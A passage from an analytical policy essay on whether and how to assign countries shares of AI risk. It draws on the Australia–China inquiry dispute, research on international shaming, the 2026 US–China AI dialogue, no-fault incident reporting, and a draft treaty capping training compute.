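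In April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry. A week later the Chinese ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed duties of 80.5% on Australian barley. Restrictions on wine, coal and other goods followed, and the barley duties lasted until 2023.

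The timing suggests retaliation, but the call for an inquiry was not the only cause. China had begun its barley investigation in November 2018. The two countries had also quarrelled over Australia's ban on Huawei equipment in its 5G networks and its laws against foreign interference. In November 2020, Chinese diplomats gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the call for an inquiry.

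China agreed to some international inquiry. On 19 May 2020, the day the barley duties took effect, it supported a World Health Assembly resolution with more than 130 sponsors that called for an impartial evaluation of the international response, including work on the source of the virus. The resolution did not blame China. A joint team from China and the World Health Organization (WHO) worked in Wuhan in early 2021. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, later said that the team had struggled to get raw data. In July 2021 China rejected a plan for a second phase that included laboratory audits. Four years later the WHO's expert group was still asking China for genetic sequences from early patients and for information about the laboratories.

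Softer wording got investigators into China but did not get them the evidence. The accusations are also unlikely to explain all of the secrecy, since Chinese authorities were restricting information about the outbreak before Australia spoke up. After an AI disaster, the logs that could show what happened would probably be on one company's servers, and the company's home government could keep foreign investigators from seeing them.

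### Criticism from rivals and criticism from friends

*The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Rochelle Terman, 2023) argues that governments criticise rivals readily because they have little to lose. The rival's leaders can dismiss the criticism as hostility, and may gain support at home by defying it. Governments criticise friends less often, but a friend's criticism has more effect because the target values the relationship.

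Some of the evidence comes from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments make recommendations about each other's human rights records and the state under review announces which it accepts. Terman and Voeten found in 2018 that governments were more lenient with their strategic partners, but that states accepted recommendations from partners more often than substantively identical ones from countries with weaker ties to them.

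Accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out, so this is only partial evidence that friendly criticism changes behaviour. AI also differs from human rights because it endangers the foreign critic too, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as meddling. Still, if Terman is right, an American institute's estimate that China causes 40% of AI risk would achieve little in Beijing. The same estimate might have more influence if it came from Singapore, Brazil or a Chinese institute.

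### The United States and China in 2026

The American and Chinese governments began 2026 with no official talks on AI safety. They had held one round in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That changed in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited China and he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments (aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)), a risk both governments can discuss without accusing each other. China's foreign ministry called the two countries the leading AI powers and said they needed to work together (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental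 dialogue on AI* (2026)).

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for global cooperation but also presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. According to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Beijing answered Amodei, who runs a company, as it would answer a rival state, which is roughly what one would expect from Terman's work.

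Chinese commentators also made claims about responsibility. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on major countries to bear responsibility for AI. Liu Chong, of a Chinese state think tank, thought American companies should disclose first. There is a reasonable case for his view, since American companies had the most capable models and most of the known incidents. But if China waited for the United States to finish disclosing, nobody would learn much about Chinese models.

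The official talks went ahead despite these exchanges. The first round took place in the United States in September, during trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American and Chinese texts use different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both, and the American text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" throughout, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Governments that could not publish the same name would have had much more trouble publishing a percentage for each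 country's share of the risk. Berkowitz also notes that neither side had made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

In October, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States both had "the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). He was using "responsibility" in the sense of being able to act, which Americans could accept without admitting that they had caused anything.

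Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed possible topics for the next round of talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("what the United States and China will discuss in November"). They were shared definitions and grades of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. A person close to the Chinese negotiators had said that there was too little time in September to deal with specifics. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could start building trust before the federal government did.

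Bessent's agenda overlapped with this. Before leaving for China in November, he said the two sides should use the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. When Bessent announced their understanding on human control of military AI, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Earlier that week, the US government had tightened limits on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Bessent said the competition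 had nothing to do with the military understanding. So far, accusations and export controls have not stopped the two governments from talking.

The understanding has little content. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The United States has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

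The two governments scheduled the second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November (udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Searches of English and Chinese news found no report that it had taken place or of any result. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

None of the known agreements assigns either country a share of the risk. The two governments got as far as an incident channel without deciding which of them is more dangerous, which suggests that the first steps do not require attribution. Later steps might, because they could involve large expenses or sacrifices to divide, whereas definitions and phone lines cost almost nothing.

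### Designs that limit the damage

Researchers could publish a range of shares along with the assumptions that produce each end. A range like the trial calculation's 31% to 75% for the United States makes it harder to present one number as a scientific finding. But a Chinese official can still accurately quote the 75%, and an American official the 31%. A range that wide is also not useful for dividing costs between countries.

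A joint panel of US and Chinese scientists could agree on definitions and on how to count compute, tests and incidents, and leave it to others to calculate each country's share of the risk. The panel could build on an unofficial US–China dialogue. At its thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants discussed how to grade AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control" (CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025)). A prize-winning student essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), argues that joint research on governing AI intensified while cooperation on policy broke down.

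Governments tend to interfere when an international scientific panel gets close to attribution. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lets governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. In Berlin in 2014, they removed from one summary the figures that sorted emissions by groups of countries, though the figures stayed in the full report. An AI panel could avoid this by not giving governments a veto, but governments would then be less willing to share secret data with it or accept its findings.

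A no-fault reporting system for AI would let companies and governments report escapes and intrusions without admitting blame. It could follow the system that NASA has run since 1976, which lets American pilots report their own mistakes. Aviation regulators generally don't use these reports to punish pilots, except for crimes and accidents, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

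*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could reassure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. In such a crisis, a quick report would help most if its sender did not first have to settle who was at fault.

Some governments would stay silent anyway. After the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on a convention that requires them to notify others of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Yet when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium in the autumn of 2017, no country reported being its source. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for governments that fail to report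 AI incidents. That is a sensible response to silence, but someone would again have to assign fault by deciding who had broken the rule.

Governments can agree on what developers must do from now on without addressing past conduct. Gilad Abiri proposes this in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has also shown interest in testing models before release. A duty to test applies to every frontier developer, so negotiators can write it without calculating anyone's share of the risk.

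Duties that ignore past conduct favour whoever gained from it. A leading American developer could meet a new testing duty with staff and equipment it already has, while a smaller Chinese or Indian company would have to acquire both, and people harmed by earlier releases would receive nothing. The duty would also mean little unless it were defined and could be checked. The understanding on military AI, for example, is a forward-looking duty, but outsiders currently have no way to tell whether either army is following it.

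*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would set the same limits for every member, whatever its share of the risk. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Owners of clusters with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about two ordinary AI servers, would have to move them to sites that inspectors could monitor.

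The ceiling is 100 to 1,000 times lower than governments' emerging reference range for frontier models. But a fixed ceiling would become less restrictive as training became more efficient. If the compute needed to match a given model kept falling by a factor of 16 a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could in two years match a model that takes about 2.6 × 10²⁶ today. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly if developers couldn't run large experiments, but the possibility of such gains helps explain why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

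Equal limits would affect countries unequally. The United States would give up its lead and most of the return on its private AI investment, and China would give up the chance to overtake it. Either government might demand something in exchange, which would restart the argument about shares. The inspections would also need funding, though countries could use the UN scale to divide that cost.

For now, politics is a bigger obstacle than fairness. Kyle Chan of Brookings told journalists in November that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Trump reportedly said after the Shenzhen meeting that both he and Xi wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). But he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reports. A treaty that banned training runs above a fixed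 size and required foreign inspections would be hard to reconcile with that position.
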